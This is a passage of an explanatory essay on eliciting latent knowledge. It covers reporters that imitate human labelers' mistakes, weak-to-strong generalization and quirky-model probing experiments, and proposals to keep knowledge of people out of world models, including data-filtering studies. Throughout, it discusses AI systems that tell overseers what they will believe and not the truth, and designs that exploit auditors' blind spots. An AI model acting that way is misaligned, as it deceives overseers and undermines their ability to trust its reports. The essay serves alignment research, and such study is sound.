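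Finally, researchers would look for the few labels that do the most damage. This requires some cases where the two reporters give different answers. They could calculate which training examples push the reporter towards the simulator's answers, and either check those labels more carefully or drop them. That would take much less work than taking extreme care over a billion labels.

Christiano proposed in 2021, in the same piece as the two-headed repair, that labels need not be perfect as long as they were not wrong in any way the model could identify. In his example, a person glances into a room to count the chairs and misses one hidden from view. People who study the video later also miss it, so the wrong count stays in the training set.

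If the model doesn't know about the chair either, an honest reporter gives the same wrong count and isn't penalized. If the model knows about the chair but not why people would miss it, the simulator can't predict the error. The label favours the simulator only if the model knows both, and then it may be possible to get the model to explain the error. The labelers could withdraw their confident judgment if they found the explanation plausible enough, even without confirming it.

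Christiano worried that a model might learn to invent plausible stories about errors. Training wouldn't penalise or reward this, so he hoped the other parts of his proposal would favour honesty. He also suggested not collecting labels where a strong adversary is trying to mislead people. He had no finished method, but was relatively optimistic that dataset errors were a more ordinary machine-learning problem than the tendency to learn the simulator even from perfect data.

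### Weak supervisors and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what a capable model learns from flawed labels. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had learned only to predict text and spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The small model plays the role of the annotator, and its mistakes represent the annotator's mistakes.

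They compared the larger model, or student, with its supervisor and with an identical model trained on correct labels, which they call the ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

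On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of it. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. This last result is weak evidence about translation, because the correct answers in that task are themselves people's judgments.

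The students did copy some errors. Their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, at least 10 of those 80 points come from shared mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data ended. On the language benchmarks, stopping each run at its most accurate point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but this isn't a usable method because finding that point requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and recommends against training the strong model too long on weak labels.

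But the largest students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model may find a smaller one's errors hard to fit, at least with limited data. They also added a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes.

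These results may overstate how well reporters that learn from people would do. A model trained on human writing has learned far more about people than about the mistakes of a small GPT model. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency, and warn that imitating the supervisor may be easier to avoid in their experiments than it will be later. The students were also trained on text by people who knew the answers, which could make correct answers unusually easy to draw out.

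One of their smaller experiments comes closer to a reporter on a world model. They froze DINO, an image model trained without labels, and trained a linear probe on its internal numbers to predict photograph labels produced by AlexNet, an older and weaker image model. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. The probe on the larger version of DINO reached 64.2%, which recovered 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and a probe trained on correct labels (74.9%). DINO had no particular reason to represent AlexNet's mistakes, much as a model trained on road footage has little reason to represent an annotator's. But nothing in the photographs was hidden, and DINO doesn't predict what happens next, as a world model does.

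### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also varied the errors directly. In one experiment, they recorded a GPT-4-family model's internal numbers on science questions. The supervisor was a linear probe that took only some of those numbers as input. The student took all of them, so it could represent the supervisor exactly. They trained the supervisor on 10,000 examples and had it label another 13,000.

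The student hardly improved on its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. In a second version, the student was trained on correct labels with some flipped at random, so that the labels were as accurate as the supervisor's but the mistakes were unpredictable. The student became substantially more accurate than these labels. In a third version, the labels came from a supervisor that read 300 of the numbers, and some were then flipped at random. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. It ignored the random flips and kept the predictable errors, as expected from the argument about the two reporters.

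Another experiment held the error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong. The researchers flipped the labels of random examples, of the longest or shortest questions, or of the questions on which a strong model was most or least confident. The results varied widely. Students learned the errors on the longest questions much faster than a weak model's natural errors, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

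A model can copy the errors on long questions by detecting length, without modeling the supervisor. This is also a difficulty for Christiano's standard. A model could learn that long questions get reversed labels without representing why, and asking it to explain the labelers' mistake might then produce nothing useful.

In the experiment closest to changing the overseer model, Burns and colleagues added to every prompt a sentence in which a speaker gave the weak model's label as an opinion and asked what the student thought. The task and the training labels stayed the same, but the student could now match every label by reading one word. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it, although the term still helped on several tasks.

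This is strong evidence that easy access to the supervisor's answer can decide what a student learns, but the case is extreme. A driving model that contains a model of its overseer would not hold the annotator's label for each clip as a ready-made word, so a reporter would still have to do some work to simulate her. The experiment covers only the case where simulation takes almost no work, so it doesn't show how much work simulation would have to take before training favors the translator.

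### Errors that a representation can express

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains mathematically why a student copies some mistakes and not others. The paper treats each model as able to express only certain patterns of answers through its main internal features, which it calls principal representations. Let y be the labels to be learned, P_w the operation that keeps the part of y that the weak model can express, and P_s the same for the strong model. The performance that the strong model loses by learning from the weak one depends on:

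P_s(I − P_w)y

I is the identity matrix, so (I − P_w)y is the part of y that the weak model can't learn. P_s keeps the part of that which the strong model could have learned.

In the driving example, the correct labels contain two patterns, one of visible injuries and one of hidden injuries, but an annotator's labels contain only the visible pattern. If the world model represents both, a reporter trained on her labels learns only the visible pattern, whereas one trained on correct labels would learn both. If the world model represents nothing about hidden injuries, her mistakes don't make the reporter worse, because it couldn't have learned the hidden pattern anyway. This matches Christiano's view that an annotator's failure to notice a chair does no harm if the model doesn't represent the chair either.

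The formula has no separate term for an overseer model. A representation of hidden injuries is enough for the reporter to learn to leave them out. The paper's supervisors make mistakes because they can't express part of the answer, but annotators can also make mistakes out of habit, such as trusting a confident voice in the footage. What the world model represents about people probably matters more for mistakes of this second kind.

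### Labeling only the easy cases

Developers could avoid many label errors by labeling only cases that people can judge reliably, as Christiano and colleagues proposed for the SmartVault. The reporter would then have to do well on harder cases than any it trained on.

Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles, using correct answers and varying only the difficulty. Models trained on easy puzzles did well on average, even when every training puzzle had a difficulty rating of 800 or less. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did no better than the same models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, though accuracy generally improved when the training set included harder ones.

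In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) combined easy training cases with a character who makes systematic mistakes. They built 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, each with both correct and plausible but wrong answers. Under the wrong rule for addition, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high. Under the wrong rule for capital cities, the capital is the most populous city in the region.

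They then fine-tuned eight open models on each set, which gave 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follows the wrong rule when it contains "Bob". They trained linear probes on the models' activations in Alice's contexts and tested the probes in Bob's.

Alice's labels are consistent with two kinds of probe, one that reads what is true and one that reads what the model is about to output. In Bob's contexts, the first should still give correct answers, while the second should give Bob's answers. This resembles the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator, with the named character in place of the human.

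The probes mostly followed the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. It scored an AUROC of 0.79 (guessing scores 0.5), between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which they report as 75% of the gap.

However, probes trained on the same correct labels could behave differently depending on which layer they read. Probes on middle layers usually gave correct answers whoever was speaking, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as the best one on the training distribution. A developer can find this layer without knowing any of the correct answers in Bob's contexts.

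They also tested two methods that find a direction in the activations without labels, by comparing each statement with its negation. Wrong labels can hardly affect these methods, which need only enough correct labels to decide which end of the direction means "true". The methods rarely followed the model's output, but they recovered only 54% of the gap on the harder test. When the researchers trained them on all the examples, including Bob's, the methods recovered 15% and 36%.

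Mallen and colleagues' main test is encouraging about probes trained on correct labels. Most of them still reported the truth when the models had learned to give the answers of a mistaken person, Bob. But the mistakes were in the models' outputs, not in the probes' labels, so the result doesn't show how many labels can be wrong before a probe stops reporting the truth. The researchers also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts and moved them to Alice's, where the models answered correctly. These probes tended to keep giving Bob's wrong answers instead of following the model's output, so the labels largely determined what they learned. Bob is much simpler than an annotator, though, since a single rule determines each of his answers.

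Later work has used these models to test ways of drawing out knowledge. *MechELK* (2026) includes them among its benchmarks and scores a method by how often its answers match the truth. This score doesn't show whether the wrong answers are random or match what Bob would say, which matters for detecting a human simulator. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model instead of a separate probe. The persona has access to the model's latent states, which might help it put them into words. It could presumably also use whatever the model knows about the people who label its answers.

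### Changing only the overseer model

Burns and colleagues changed how easily the student could predict the labels, and Mallen and colleagues gave all their models the same kind of mistaken character. Neither group compared two models that differed only in what they knew about the labeler.

Researchers could run a direct test with two copies of one world model that accepts text. They would train one copy further on descriptions of how annotators watch driving clips, including the collisions they miss, and the other on equally long descriptions of road surfaces. They would then train identical reporters on both copies with the same flawed labels, and count how often each reporter repeated the annotators' mistakes on simulated clips where the truth was known.

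As a check, the researchers could also run the test with randomly flipped labels. The descriptions of annotators shouldn't help either reporter predict random flips, so a difference that appeared with random flips too would have to come from something else, such as one copy having lost some of its knowledge of the road. The researchers could also repeat the test with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels to measure how many labels it takes for a predictable mistake to change the reporter's answer, instead of relying on an assumed lead of 41,000 bits.

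## Keeping information about people out of the world model

If an overseer model shortens the human simulator, engineers could try to build a world model that contains little information about people. On the earlier figures, the direct translator would then be 41,000 bits shorter than the human simulator, if translation is simple. To keep this advantage, engineers would leave material about how people think and judge out of the training data and hide the details of the labeling process from the system.

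### Audits and bugs

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged researchers to develop safe AI systems that don't model people. They use "human model" to mean a model of how people evaluate things, such as one that predicts whether a person would approve of a described outcome. An overseer model is a human model in this sense.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an audit is weaker evidence when the AI can model the auditors. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transit network, and planners check the design before it is built. If the AI knows only about transport, a design that looks good to the planners is probably good, because the AI had no way to target their blind spots. An AI that can also predict what the planners will approve might produce a design that they like but that serves passengers badly. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to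 a student studying past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of understanding.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 designs have a serious flaw. If the planners catch 90% of the flaws, they approve 10 flawed designs and 900 good ones, so about 1% of approved designs are flawed. If the AI's knowledge of the planners shifts the flaws to places where the planners catch only 20%, they approve 80 flawed designs, and the share rises to about 8%. Similarly, when engineers check a reporter against people's judgments, agreement is better evidence of honesty if the reporter has little information about those people.

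Leaving out human models doesn't completely remove the problem. Engineers who keep rejecting and debugging systems until one passes the audit are also selecting for systems that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker, because it acts between versions of a system rather than constantly within one.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that bugs are more dangerous in a system that contains information about what people value. OpenAI had such a bug while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on people's ratings. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, and a second reversal in the same change kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a good psychological model of a person makes it easier to manipulate them, and that a detailed enough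 model of a person could itself suffer.

### Lost usefulness, and overseers who teach the system about themselves

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to use a system without human models well. A theorem prover doesn't by itself identify which problems are worth solving. Many tasks also contain information about people. A transit network has to suit its passengers, and even a set of abstract puzzles reveals something about whoever wrote them.

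Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, argued that a system with little information about what people want will be less useful, because each bit of that information halves the range of behaviours the system might adopt. Developers would have to accept this disadvantage while their competitors did not. Shah thought this feasible only if the world coordinated very strongly or one developer had a large enough lead that it could hold back.

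He and Garrabrant later discussed how oversight can give a system information about people. If graders score only the results of a physics system, the scores need not reveal much about the graders. If they also score its reasoning, the system learns what people consider good reasoning. Shah guessed that this would increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, though he said he had made up the number. He thought it would add about 1% in a sales or marketing system, because the task already requires much knowledge of people.

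Labels used to train a reporter can also reveal information about the people who write them. An annotator who marks the truck clip "no one hurt" reveals less than one who adds that she assumed the cyclist rode on. The explanation might help engineers notice her mistake, but it would also provide information a human simulator could use to model how she reasons about parts of a scene she can't see.

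By the time of that discussion, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He thought overseers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but had little hope that they could tell legitimate modeling of people from attempts to manipulate them, so a complete ban on modeling people would be easier to check. Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He also doubted that a system far more capable than people would stay ignorant of them, since it could learn about them quickly if it had a reason to. Another critic warned that efforts to reduce human modeling might leave the remaining modeling implicit and harder to find.

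### Why Christiano rejected secrecy

In 2021, Christiano considered hiding information about people from the world model as a way to avoid the human simulator. He agreed that a system with no such information would have nothing to reuse, but thought that some would inevitably leak in. The things people make show how they think. For example, a convex mirror at a junction marks a place where drivers can't see what is coming. A world model that learned to predict roads could absorb a good deal of this information, and the simulator might be able to use knowledge that the translator couldn't.

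Christiano thought moderate leakage might be fine, though it would make him uncomfortable. Both reactions are reasonable given the illustrative figures, in which the simulator is missing 50,000 bits about people. The translator stays ahead until leaks supply 41,000 of those bits, but leaks of 30,000 bits would cut its lead to 11,000. If 2% of the labels were wrong and the simulator could predict which, that 11,000-bit lead would disappear after about 78,000 labels. With no leaks, the translator's lead would last for about 290,000 labels.

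Engineers can't keep information about people out of the training questions. To teach a reporter what "hurt" means, they have to give it many examples of what the labelers call hurt, and those examples also show what the labelers conclude from particular footage. Christiano thought the examples would contain enough information to infer how people model the world. If so, hiding everything else wouldn't help where the mismatch argument applies and translation is more complex than a simulator built from scratch.

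His broader objection was to "security through obscurity". Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows how a cipher works and keep only the key secret, because methods leak and keys are easy to replace. A plan that depends on hiding human psychology has no replaceable key, because the facts about people stay the same while the system that must not discover them gets better at inference.

Christiano sometimes hoped to make the labeling process too complex for a simulator to predict by adding machine-learning systems to it, rather than by concealing it. Suppose the annotators used assistants that measured every vehicle's path and searched each frame for reflections. Even with a full description of this process, the simulator would have to reproduce the assistants' calculations to predict the labels. Engineers could add stronger assistants as the world model improved. Christiano compares this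 to hiding a secret key, or to giving the defender more computing power than the attacker. The protection would be weak if the assistants rarely changed the annotators' answers, because a simulator of an unaided annotator would then match nearly every label.

Engineers could also try to remove information about people during training. They would train an adversary to extract facts about people from the latent state, and train the world model to make the adversary fail. This works best with a random secret, which the adversary can get only from the latent state. An adversary could learn facts about people elsewhere and answer correctly even if the latent state contained none of them. Limiting the adversary's time or computing power would reduce this problem, but the world model could then keep the information in a scrambled form that the adversary was too weak to read.

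Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training. He acknowledged that hiding information invalidated his specific arguments for expecting a human simulator, and said he might reconsider the idea if other approaches failed.

### A mind-blind reporter

Calvin McCarter, who entered the 2022 ELK prize contest, proposed leaving the world model alone and restricting the reporter. Engineers would train a separate model to predict what a person would believe about each situation. A detector would then try to reconstruct that model's internal activations from the reporter's activations, and the reporter's training would penalise it when the detector succeeded:

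L_total(r) = L(r) + λ · S(r)

This penalty has the same form as the complexity penalty, with S(r), a measure of the detector's success, in place of C(r). McCarter calls the result "mind-blindness". The penalty applies to the information in the reporter's activations because the reporter could deliberately do badly on a test of its ability to predict people.

With this method, a driving model could keep what it needs to predict pedestrians. The proposal received an honourable mention, though McCarter had not fully analysed whether it worked against the known counterexamples. One of these is a scrambled simulator, whose activations the detector might not recognise. McCarter argues that disguising a simulation while running it on real inputs would be harder for a reporter than disguising its answers.

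The penalty could also harm the direct translator. When a car hits a cyclist in full view, the viewer's belief matches the facts, so activations that represent the injury help the detector reconstruct the belief. Engineers could apply the penalty only to clips where the two differ, but they would have to know which clips those are. A driving simulator could supply some of them.

### Training only on technical subjects

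In Hubinger's 2020 proposal, STEM AI, engineers would train the world model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it was not modeling anything else. He expected such a system to be much less able to trick people, and useful for problems such as predicting how proteins fold.

Restricting the world model's subject matter makes it harder for a reporter to become a human simulator but does not rule it out, because the reporter could still learn from its labels how people judge, as in the weather map example.

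Hubinger warned that a system confined to technical problems might still build other systems that weren't. He also thought it couldn't help with research on aligning AI with people, because its safety depends on not thinking about them, and that it might speed up dangerous technology without making advanced AI any safer. Shah noted that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, already does useful science without modeling people, but he would have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general this way. He thought learning from people how to reason was so much easier that it would probably be the best approach in most cases.

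### How much filtering keeps out

Developers have tested data filtering mainly as a way to withhold dangerous knowledge from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that lacked biological knowledge related to weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller set used at the end of training.

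Researchers filtered one kind of text out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. On a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no loss in general ability. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of the withheld kind of text, the filtering held up for 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

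Other studies found that models later gained the knowledge withheld from them. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), Marosi and Antal withheld training data on several subjects and skills, including almost all text about the programming language Rust. The table shows the results of supplying the missing data.

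| Study | Model size | Data supplied afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, weapons-related biology | 6.9 billion parameters | 300 million tokens, or 0.055% of the original training tokens | The knowledge stayed low |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Less than 0.2% of the original training tokens | Matched the unfiltered model |
| *Beyond Data Filtering*, biology | Not comparable | About 85 to 91 million tokens, depending on the filter | Relearned the subject |
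| Marosi and Antal, Rust | 7 billion | 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed | Closed half the accuracy gap |

The percentages don't all have the same denominator, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that O'Brien and colleagues' models might have recovered with more data. The Rust model was given up to 13% of its training tokens again, a far larger share than their models received. At 13%, the share of its Rust programs that compiled had risen from 18% to 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

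*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern outside ordinary text. A model pretrained without viral proteins still scored 0.063 lower in rank correlation on virus tests than an unfiltered model after both received the same further training. The gap disappeared when the filtered model was trained on the withheld data first. *DETER* (2026) reports that, in models of up to a billion parameters, actively suppressing a subject during training as well as filtering it makes relearning harder. Engineers could perhaps suppress the ability to predict labelers in the same way, if they had a good test for it.

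Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using information in its input. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a prompt with a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A world model trained without data about annotators could likewise use the labeling instructions if engineers included them in its input.

### Why knowledge of people is harder to filter

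O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and they offer this as an explanation for why filtering toxic text worked less well in earlier studies. The labelers' instructions, the four-second limit and the size of their screens are precise facts, so engineers could probably withhold them. But a simulator of a typical viewer would still misjudge the truck clip without them, and evidence about what typical viewers notice and assume runs through almost everything people write, so no list of terms could filter it out.

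A model can also learn much of a skill from data that contains no examples of it. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which neither king was ever in check. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the player's move highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, while models that had seen checks did so in 68% to 71%. The models trained without checks had learned what good moves look like from the rest of chess. Similarly, a driving model could learn what is conspicuous in a street from how drivers and pedestrians react, without seeing an annotator's label.

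Marosi and Antal give a formula for how much of a skill remains when a model keeps only a fraction f of the skill's training examples:

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

Here odds(1) and odds(0) are the odds that a model gives a legal escape from check after training on all of these examples or none of them, respectively. If those odds were 50 to 1 and 1 to 1, a model that kept a tenth of the examples would reach 5.9 to 1. As the models improved at chess in general, the ratio of odds(0) to odds(1) fell from about 0.13 to 0.014, so the filtered models fell further behind. But better chess models also needed less data to learn the missing skill. The best ones needed less than 1% of the data a new model would need, or between 3% and 8% counting the steps that restarted their training.

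This combination is awkward for an engineer who wants to keep an overseer model out. A test might show that a better world model predicts annotators relatively poorly, while a reporter would need fewer labels to make up the difference. Training a reporter returns withheld data, because the labels are examples of exactly the judgments that the filter removed. There are usually few labels compared with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted, which gives some reason for hope. But their test measured factual knowledge, and none of these studies withheld knowledge of how people judge.

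### Footage alone, or a language model as the starting point

Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a computer-generated environment to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human-made text and video. A model trained only on road footage would fall between the two. The footage would show people walking, braking and looking round, and the signs and mirrors they put up for one another, but not people describing what they had seen. GAIA-2 comes close to being such a model, except that it also takes input from CLIP.

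Cosmos 3 started from a language model, so its engineers would have had to filter that model's training text to keep out information about people. Removing the information after training would be less effective. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned it and then had it removed.

The translator's lead over the simulator also depends on the starting point. On the earlier figures, the lead is only 200 bits if both can reuse what a language model knows, and 41,000 bits if they start from a model trained on footage alone. If 2% of labels were wrong in ways the simulator could predict, about 1,400 labels would be enough to cancel the 200-bit lead. These numbers assume that translation from the footage model is simple, which nobody has shown for a real driving model.

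Engineers would also have to keep the reporter simple. A small network that answers only "Is anyone hurt?" can learn that one concept from the labels. For a reporter that answers open questions, they would probably attach a language model, as in V-JEPA 2, and the language model would bring back the knowledge of people they had kept out of the world model.

Engineers could adapt a control from Marosi and Antal's study to test whether they had kept information about people out of a world model. To check that a model's quick recovery was specific to the missing skill, Marosi and Antal also taught it a false rule of equal difficulty. In chess, the model needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the false rule as to recover the skill. Engineers could likewise train one reporter on annotators' labels and another on labels with an invented pattern of mistakes that was equally common and regular.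 If the first reporter needed far fewer labels to learn the annotators' mistakes than the second needed to learn the invented ones, the world model would still contain something about how people judge.
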